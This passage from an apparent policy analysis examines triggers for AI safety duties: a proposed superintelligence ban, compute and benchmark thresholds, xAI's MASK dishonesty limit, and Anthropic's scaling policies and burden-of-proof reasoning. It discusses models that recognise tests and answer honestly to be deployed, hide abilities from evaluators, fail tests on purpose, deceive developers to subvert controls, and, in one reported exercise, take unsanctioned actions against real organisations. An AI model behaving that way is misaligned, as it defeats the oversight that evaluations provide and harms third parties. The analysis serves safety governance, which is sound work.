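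The bill also covers systems that have not reached superintelligence but display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six. Reason quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and reports that another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of these traits, even for use inside the company.

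Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People might argue over whether a speed-up counts as "greatly", but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

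The objection is right about the wording. Most of the traits concern what a system can do, and the bill, as these accounts describe it, sets no minimum level for several of them. Any fluent chatbot can deceive a person if someone instructs it to. The phrase "could lead to" hardly limits the list, since nobody knows what leads to superintelligence, though a court could rely on it to read the list narrowly.

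The sponsors may intend, in part, to cover existing systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments, based on companies' own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom expects the current path to end in an "existential catastrophe". On this view, a trigger that requires unmistakable superintelligence would come too late, so the law has to apply at early signs.

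That is a good argument for having precursor traits, but a weaker one for this particular list. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. If the traits cover ordinary chatbots, the ban would reach much further than that assurance suggests. The bill's separate pause on advanced systems at least has a numerical threshold, 10²⁵ training operations, so a developer can tell whether it applies.

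Anthropic's threshold and the Act are about equally vague, but vagueness has much worse consequences in the Act. A developer that wrongly decides it has met Anthropic's threshold writes an unnecessary argument. Under the Act, a developer could face prison, for up to 20 years in some cases, if it wrongly decides that its system isn't covered, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague to tell people what it forbids. The drafters could keep the early warning by attaching a lighter duty to each trait, such as notifying the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and banning only systems that the department has examined and named.

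Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A single property would be easier to debate than six, but the drafters would have to start by defining the term, which the present bill uses once without a definition.

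## Stand-in measures: compute, benchmarks, precursors and incidents

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act ties its pause on advanced systems to the number of calculations in a training run. That number is a stand-in measure, an easily checked quantity used in place of the property that matters. A drafter choosing a stand-in needs to know how closely it tracks the property, how easily a developer or a model can game it, and how soon it will go out of date.

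| Stand-in | Tracks the property? | Easy to game? | Goes out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, through general capability | Partly, by copying a larger model | Within a few years |
| Benchmark cut-off | Only as well as the benchmark does | Yes, especially if the questions are public | Often within a year |
| Precursor ability | Its absence is informative, its presence less so | Yes, if a model fails on purpose | Once every leading model has it |
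| Observed incident | Closely, but after the fact | Yes, by not looking | Slowly |
| Use or access | No, it tracks exposure to the model | Yes, by relabelling users | Slowly |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as additions). California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

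Compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls it an "imperfect proxy" because some small models may be dangerous and many large ones harmless. It recommends using compute at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same number of operations. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an illustration from Anthropic in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, California's threshold, would take 10²⁵, the European threshold, in a little over two years. Developers can reduce the operations needed further by training a small model on a large one's written reasoning, which xAI (2025) describes as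 highly effective for reproducing advanced capabilities.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs, and more of that can make a model more dangerous without any further training. In a simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues discuss, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

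The European law partly allows for these problems. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps the 10²⁵ figure in its proposals for US legislation but accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold might make more sense.

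### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI published one of the most exact triggers any developer has written for how a model tends to behave. Its condition for deploying a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark with 1,000 public scenarios. Testers ask a model a question under pressure to lie, ask it again neutrally, and count a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts a belief the model otherwise holds consistently. In one scenario, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

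| Model | Date of result | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version |
| Grok 4.5 | Later in 2026 | 0.67%, on a regraded version |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reported a rate well above the limit. xAI released the model anyway. It reasoned that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit had no exception for either reason.

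The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises both the breach and the limit. Its main objection is that MASK measures the wrong thing. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is putting helpfulness before honesty, whereas the model people fear acts honestly until it has a chance to pursue its own goals, and MASK can't distinguish that model from an honest one. The post also considers 50 per cent far too high, partly because a model that doesn't lie may still not be honest. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent. In the rest, it mostly evaded the question or had no clear belief.

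These objections are convincing, but the limit was easier to check than the vaguer triggers in other companies' frameworks. Anyone who compared two published numbers could see that xAI had broken it.

xAI (2025) kept the limit in its December edition, written to comply with Senate Bill 53. The edition in force since 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) has no MASK limit and no other numerical cut-off. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It also uses a new grading rule, under which obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. That is a reasonable correction, since a model playing a zoo employee isn't deceiving anyone in the sense people fear. But it means that nobody can read the fall from 27 to 0.67 per cent as a gain in honesty.

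Limits on capability benchmarks can go out of date even faster. In February, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave an example limit of 15 per cent on a virology test. Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on it. Grok 4, released that July, scored 60 per cent on the test's text-only questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI's August framework had no limit for the test.

### Goodhart's law

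The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. This means that when a developer treats a trigger's measure as a target, the measure's link to the goal weakens or breaks. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Form | How the link fails | Example |
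|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best score is partly luck | A developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest dishonesty rate, which then lies more often on fresh questions |
| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Training pushes the dishonesty rate to zero, and the model gets there by evading every question |
| Causal | Changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged | A developer adds an instruction to be honest, which improves the score but not the model's hidden aims |
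| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the measure | A model recognises the test and answers honestly so that people will deploy it |

The regressional form can occur even when everyone acts in good faith, and its size is predictable. Suppose that half the variation in scores comes from the property and half from chance, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, half of a version's lead over the average score is then due to luck and disappears when the version is tested on new questions.

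Developers already do something close to the causal example. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that instructing models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12 per cent, and xAI's framework describes a standing instruction not to deceive users.

Each form needs a different remedy. Testing with new questions corrects for luck, and counting evasions separately would reveal a model that never answers. For the causal form, testers need evidence that the score changes when the property does. The adversarial form is the hardest to address because a model or developer can adapt to whatever the drafter changes.

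Developers are also more likely to game measures of some properties than of others. A low dishonesty score helps a developer both sell its model and stay within the limit. A low score on a capability benchmark also keeps the developer within the limit, but it makes the model harder to sell.

### Precursors

A precursor is an ability that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. Holden Karnofsky uses "tripwires" for capabilities that would call for new safeguards if they appeared. A drafter can choose a tripwire that a model would reach before it could cause the feared outcome. Apollo Research proposes breaking a dangerous capability down into "precursory capabilities", each at some distance from a final red line. Developers would report each one to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it in internal tests.

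If sabotage without detection requires stealth, a model that lacks stealth can't do it. A model that has stealth may still be unable to, so testing for precursors such as stealth gives early warning but also causes false alarms. Precursors are therefore best suited to triggering light duties, such as reporting or further testing.

However, the assumption that a dangerous ability requires a particular precursor is often a guess, and abilities don't always arrive in the expected order. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis that put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at writing attack code, but less clearly ahead at finding vulnerabilities. A trigger based on finding vulnerabilities could have missed a model that was already good at exploiting them. Precursors also become outdated as models improve. Models already perform at expert level on virology questions, so a trigger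 based on that would now apply to every leading developer.

### Incidents and access

A trigger based on incidents avoids the problem of test recognition, because it depends on what a system did in real use. Anthropic proposes that large developers report four kinds of incident to a government agency within 15 days:

- someone steals a model's weights or maliciously alters them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
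- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last kind is the most useful as a warning because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt first. The others mostly apply after serious damage, like the pandemic bonds that paid late because of their exact conditions. The list still has gaps. Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions against real organisations during a cybersecurity exercise would probably have fallen outside all four kinds unless someone was physically injured.

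Incident triggers also penalise careful monitoring, since a developer that looks for incidents will find more of them than a developer that doesn't. A drafter can reduce this effect by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The trigger also needs to make the response mandatory. xAI says it "may" re-evaluate a model after certain events, including a serious incident, so an incident does not oblige it to re-evaluate.

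xAI's list also includes changes in a model's use or integration that materially increase risk. Access is easy to check in a company's records, and a permission to alter training code means the same thing whatever the model. It isn't evidence of agency or situational awareness, but it limits the harm that either could do. A drafter could require a review whenever a model gains such a permission, without first settling how agentic the model is.

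### Common minimums for three risks

Anterola and colleagues tried to find stand-ins that every company could share. They tried to turn the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research into quantitative minimums. A company could still set itself a stricter rule.

For cyber attacks and biological weapons, their common unit is expected harm:

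expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 10 per cent if the public has access to a model like Mythos Preview. If 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for ten types of attack is $67.9 billion, compared with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident. Most of the inputs are assumptions, which they chose so that harm without AI would match a published estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

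Under this calculation, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows to bring the expected harm below $1 billion. In the model, exposure is the product of four factors (who gets in, how much capability they get, how fast they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them) plus leakage through theft or insiders. If the product is 1 per cent and leakage adds another 1 per cent, the developer is over the limit, and even perfect screening of customers would remove only half of the exposure. A label such as "trusted access" is therefore no evidence of safety until someone has measured the four factors and the leakage.

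The cyber trigger depends on a test result, not on the dollar figures. A model meets the lowest level if it can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of trials set in advance. No model had done so before 2026. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. The common minimum would have covered both models, whereas in practice OpenAI added safeguards under its own threshold and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

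To guard against one lucky result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the specified interval (Clopper–Pearson), a single success in any number of trials meets this requirement. If the lower end had to exceed 5 per cent, 2 successes in 10 trials would fall short and 6 would pass. The minimum is also provisional. No regulator can yet enforce it, and both companies have since released stronger models, so its lowest level probably no longer separates the leading developers.

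For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set a minimum. Cyber attacks leave records of attempts and losses that researchers can use to correct an estimate, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Existing tests mostly cover planning and design, but an attacker must also obtain, stabilise and spread the agent. Good advice on design achieves little if one of those steps fails.

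Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a preset signal of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so chance could have determined whether a model reached a trigger set at 2.

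### A test for the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that a developer meets when its models improve at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The test has three steps, which they applied to Mythos Preview:

1. **Measure progress.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161.
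2. **Fix a baseline.** Anthropic's models rose from 122 to 138 in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16.4 points a year.
3. **Compare the new rate with the baseline.** Opus 4.5 had scored 145, so Anthropic gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline.

The model therefore didn't meet the trigger. It would have needed a score of about 175.

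The figures come from OpenAI's threshold, which is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's, which is twice the normal rate for a year. If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold implies (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress and Anthropic's implies (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months, but the two are equivalent only in that total. A developer that kept up Mythos Preview's rate for a year would gain about 20 months of extra progress without meeting the common trigger.

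The test measures the speed of progress well but doesn't identify its cause, which could be more computing power or more staff. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress increases other risks whatever causes it. The test is also retrospective, since a new model can't have contributed to the gains that produced it.

A developer could game the test by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had scored 175, waiting another 30 days would have cut its rate to about 4.1 times the baseline. Outside auditors could prevent this by dating models from the end of training. The test should stay useful longer than a fixed score, because researchers can add harder benchmarks to the index, whereas METR's time horizon is running out of tasks that models fail. But the baseline has to stay fixed. If it moved with recent results, steady acceleration would keep raising it and might never meet the trigger.

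### Combining stand-ins

Suppose three stand-ins each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated (the numbers are invented).

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one stand-in is enough | 0.8% | 27% |
| All three are necessary | 49% | 0.1% |

A developer must avoid all three conditions to escape a trigger that any one of them can set off, but only one to escape a trigger that requires all three. Anthropic's proposed law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a developer with a 10²⁶ model, $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending. xAI's reasons for releasing Grok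 Code Fast 1 had a similar effect, because they restricted a single limit to capable, widely used models.

Combining stand-ins helps much less when they fail for the same reason. If a model recognises tests, three benchmarks may all miss it, and the rate of missed models stays close to 20 per cent. Combining training records, access logs and incident reports helps more, because cheating on a benchmark doesn't change any of them.

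The right rule also depends on how burdensome the duty is. Wrongly flagging 27 per cent of harmless models is tolerable if developers only have to test them more thoroughly, but not if they have to withdraw them. A drafter could therefore require further testing whenever any one stand-in measure flags a model, and make withdrawal depend on the results.

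## Cut-offs and the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive

Even a good indicator often leaves it unclear whether a model has a property. The developer's obligations then depend on the burden of proof. A rule-in standard requires the developer to act once the evidence shows that the model has the property, while a rule-out standard requires the developer to act unless the evidence shows that the model lacks it.

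### One set of results, two answers

In May 2025 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4, which it has since superseded. Anthropic tested whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are some of the results for biological weapons.

| Test | Result for Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
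|---|---|---|
| People draft a plan over two days, with or without the model | Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times |
| Virology task 1 | 0.83 | Ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | Ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 | Better than experts on 27 |

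A developer with a rule-in standard could have released the model without new safeguards, because only one of the four results was above the level that Anthropic associated with danger and everyone in the planning trial still made critical errors. Under a rule-out standard, the virology results alone were enough to require safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a rule-out standard by requiring the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

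The planning trial shows how hard this is to apply. A ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The limits did not specify how close was too close, but Anthropic's caution was sensible because each group had only 8 to 10 people. The averages were 63 per cent with the model and 25 per cent without it, each give or take 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

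Anthropic also released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks. Both scores were in the middle zone, where the company had said it would need more evidence. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards, noting that the scores were below the rule-in limit. It had other grounds, including a ratio of only 1.70 in the planning trial. Still, a trigger should specify which limit is decisive, because a developer that can choose the limit after seeing the scores can choose the outcome.

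### Deriving a cut-off from the costs of error

Rule-in and rule-out standards are both cut-offs on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the property. If the developer acts and the model lacks the property, the mistake costs C(false alarm). If the developer does nothing and the model has the property, the mistake costs C(miss). The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

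*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose the loss is 1 unit from needless safeguards and 50 from a miss. (These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrative.) The cut-off is then 1/51, or about 2 per cent, which is a rule-out standard.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio that a cut-off implies. A developer that waits until it is 95 per cent sure before acting is behaving as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. Few developers would defend that ratio when a miss could be catastrophic, but a trigger that applies only when a model "has demonstrated" a property can commit them to a similar one.

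C(miss) includes only the loss that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the cut-off in the example rises to about 4 per cent. If they would prevent none of it, acting is never worthwhile, however likely the property is. A low cut-off is therefore justified only if the required action works.

The formula does not determine how large the losses from a false alarm or a miss are. The developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while much of the loss from a miss falls on the public. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set a higher cut-off than a regulator would, so the text should state either the cut-off or the ratio of losses used to set it.

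### What a clean test changes

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance, before testing, that a model has the property. The test detects the property in 70 per cent of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of the models that lack it (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the property, and the test wrongly clears 60 of them. The other 800 lack it, and the test clears 720. So 60 of the 780 cleared models, or 7.7 per cent, have the property. This is almost four times the 2 per cent cut-off, so the duty to act remains.

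Suppose that models with the property can conceal it, and that this cuts the test's sensitivity to 30 per cent. The test wrongly clears 140 of the 200, and the probability that a model has the property after a clean result is 140 in 860, or 16.3 per cent, so the developer has learned very little from the test.

With the original sensitivity of 70 per cent, a positive result would raise the probability to 64 per cent. A developer with a 2 per cent cut-off must therefore act whether the result is positive or clean, and one with a 95 per cent cut-off need not act in either case. The sensitivity would have to be about 93 per cent for one clean result to end the duty under the 2 per cent cut-off. Before putting a test in a trigger, a drafter should check that at least one possible result would change what the developer has to do.

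Several clean results can lower the probability further than one can. Three clean results from tests with 70 per cent sensitivity would bring it down to 0.9 per cent. With 30 per cent sensitivity, it would take eleven to get below the cut-off. Both figures assume that the tests are independent, which is seldom true of tests that a model can recognise.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If it were 5 per cent instead of 20, a clean result from the original test would lower it to 1.7 per cent and end the duty. Estimates for machine introspection differ by far more than that, so the trigger has to fix the starting probability or name someone to set it. The test's sensitivity is also hard to establish, because measuring it requires models known to have the property. Researchers can train a copy of a model to hide an ability and see how often the test catches it, though a model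 that learned to hide an ability without such training might do so differently.

### What repeated failure proves

Testers also have to judge how much they can conclude from a model's failures at a task. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *q* gives the highest success rate compatible with the failures at 95 per cent confidence. For more than a few dozen attempts, this rate is close to 3/*n*.

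| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1 per cent success rate gives an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted an autonomy task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a 10 per cent success rate easily. But a model with exactly that rate would fail all ten tries 35 per cent of the time. More attempts would reduce the error, but the policy allowed about $1,000 of computation for each, so 300 attempts at a single task could cost $300,000.

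The bound also applies only to the tasks and methods that the testers used. If the elicitation was weak, someone more skilled might get the model to succeed even after 3,000 failures. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required tests on versions of a model without safety training, with enough effort to match a realistic attacker. Even these tests may not reveal a model's best performance. On one of the virology tasks, the final versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher than the versions without safety training.

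How testers count attempts can matter just as much. On a set of questions about unusual biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That is a good reason for those questions, but the best attempt is the better measure for a task where success is obvious, such as breaking into a computer.

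### Safety margins

A drafter can allow for such errors by setting the cut-off below the level that matters. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method, and planned to test its models after every fourfold increase. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need 50% more effective compute to become dangerous.

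To set such a margin, a developer needs to know how quickly the ability grows with computation and at what level it becomes dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Because its techniques could not predict margins with confidence, it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It dropped the figure from the second version of its policy, arguing that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise margin and that specific methods go out of date. Instead, testers would informally forecast how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests.

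The sixfold figure implied a precision that nobody had, so there was good reason to remove it. But developers who are unsure how large a margin they need usually have reason to choose a larger one. The replacement wording, "sufficiently far" below a threshold, also gives outsiders nothing to check. A drafter could use a cruder margin that anyone can calculate, such as the gain between the last two generations of models. If the cut-off is 70 points and the last generation gained 15, the duty would start at 55. This could work for agency, where task length provides a rough scale. It would help little with introspection, because nobody knows what score on an introspection test would matter.

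The same revision replaced preset tests with a requirement that the company argue a model is far enough below each threshold. In the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objects that the commitment's condition now depends on the judgement of two executives instead of a test result. Another participant replies that the executives can only accept or reject a case that the model is below the threshold, and that without such a case the safeguards apply. The critic withdraws part of the complaint but still considers the new condition less objective. Putting the burden of proof on the company favours caution, but the revision also lets the company decide when it has met that burden.

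### Acting without proof

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. It had not determined that the model needed them, and called the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". The protections included classifiers and more than 100 security controls. The classifiers are separate models that read requests and answers and block content about biological weapons. The security controls, such as a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems, were meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

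The trigger was only part of the reason Anthropic activated the protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had decided after its previous model to use them for the next one, even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start improving them through use. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that its policy "allows" it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But the policy also required that standard whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The case shows that a company can act on inconclusive evidence, but it is weaker proof that a rule-out trigger can force one to.

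Anthropic also narrowed the required action that month. From 14 May, its security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the relevant danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also shows that a developer can make a strict burden of proof easier to satisfy by requiring less of itself once the trigger applies.

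The protections had several costs:

- The classifiers added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate requests.
- Staff had to vet customers who needed exemptions, such as some scientists.
- Anthropic expected the security standard to take roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.
- Work on the protections displaced other work.

The last of these is the hardest to measure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay, the person who led the policy's latest rewrite credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks. But the writer is unsure whether that goal deserved all the effort it received, and suggests that the focus on protecting weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary security. Anthropic described the overall costs as "reasonable".

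OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company treated the new product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating activated safeguards including refusals and, as Fortune (2025) reported, systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5's reasoning model and later gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating for cybersecurity.

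NTI's *Risky Business*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) was more critical because OpenAI had not said whether the security controls for a "High" model were in place. It added that outsiders would find it hard to disprove a claim that they were. A precautionary rating is easy to announce and check, but it protects people only if the accompanying safeguards are in place.

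### When nobody can rule the property out

The main objection to rule-out standards is that some will always apply. If no test can bring the probability of machine introspection below 2 per cent, a trigger with that cut-off covers every capable model indefinitely. The trigger then doesn't distinguish worrying models from ordinary ones, and it gives developers a reason to spend as little as they can on compliance.

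Anthropic's experience assessing biological weapons risk supports this, even though that threshold is much easier to test. In its 2025 policy, the company recognized that it might be unable to rule out a risk for a "substantial period" while its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

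Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and found that it also created a political problem. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case. The *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* essay argues that if a company paused development on such evidence, most people would probably see it as a false alarm.

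This is a strong argument against attaching a pause to a rule-out standard, but a much weaker one against attaching a light duty to it. By the formula above, a duty that applies constantly is justified as long as its burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. The solution is to give each duty its own cut-off. In the illustrative table below, the harm from a miss includes only what the lighter duties would not have prevented.

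| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result and test further | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Monitor the model and limit its permissions | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Withdraw the model | 50 | 100 | 33% |

After a clean test, a model would have a 7.7 per cent chance of having the property, or 16.3 per cent if the test is vulnerable to concealment. The first two duties would apply in either case. A positive result would put the chance at 64 per cent and also require withdrawal. The test result now affects what the developer has to do, which it did not under the single 2 per cent cut-off.

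Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers to argue that their systems will not commit sabotage, but allows the argument to be "relatively simple" at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need more support, such as monitoring and restrictions on what the models can do. For automated research, the company suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds could trigger less demanding safeguards, but it does not set any such thresholds.

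First steps that take little effort are most useful when they also produce evidence. For example, logging what a model does inside the company limits the damage from a dangerous model and may show whether it is dangerous. A duty to publish a statement of concern does neither, so it could stay in force for years without helping anyone find out whether the model is dangerous.

An expiry date can stop a provisional duty from becoming permanent by default. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if it ruled out the need for them, but set no deadline for deciding. Its current policy is to maintain or improve those protections for models that reach the threshold. That may be the right outcome, but a deadline would have required the company to explain it.

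An expiry date risks reversing the burden of proof. If a duty ends automatically after a year, a developer can escape it by running no tests. A safer rule would let the developer apply for release after a year if it had run an agreed set of tests, and would keep the duty in force until an outside reviewer had ruled on the application. If no test can yet detect the property, the reviewer could still release the developer from a duty that had proved useless or far more expensive than expected.

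## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an unusually detailed example of how a trigger can change while the evidence stays unclear. The company fears that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress so much that other dangers, such as new weapons, arrive before anyone is ready. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

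### The wording

The quotations for versions 2.0 and 2.1 come from Anthropic's change log, the others from the policy or the company's explanation of it.

| Version | Operative words |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for AI research (the nearest threshold was for autonomous replication) |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Systems that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: "fully automate entry-level AI research work". Higher level: "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
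| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress "in aggregate AI capabilities" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", with further conditions |

Version 3.4 still seems to be current. In mid-November, Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a report from August.

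The lower level of 2025 had a practical advantage, because a research company knows what its junior staff do all day. A model that reached it obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. The 2026 rewrite dropped this level. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires all of the following:

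- The pace is double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

A model that could do every junior researcher's job but no senior researcher's would fail the first test, and might or might not speed up progress enough to pass the second.

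### Why doubling 9 gives 81

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

A reader who took "double" to mean 18 would set the cut-off much too low. Because growth compounds, the pace has to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

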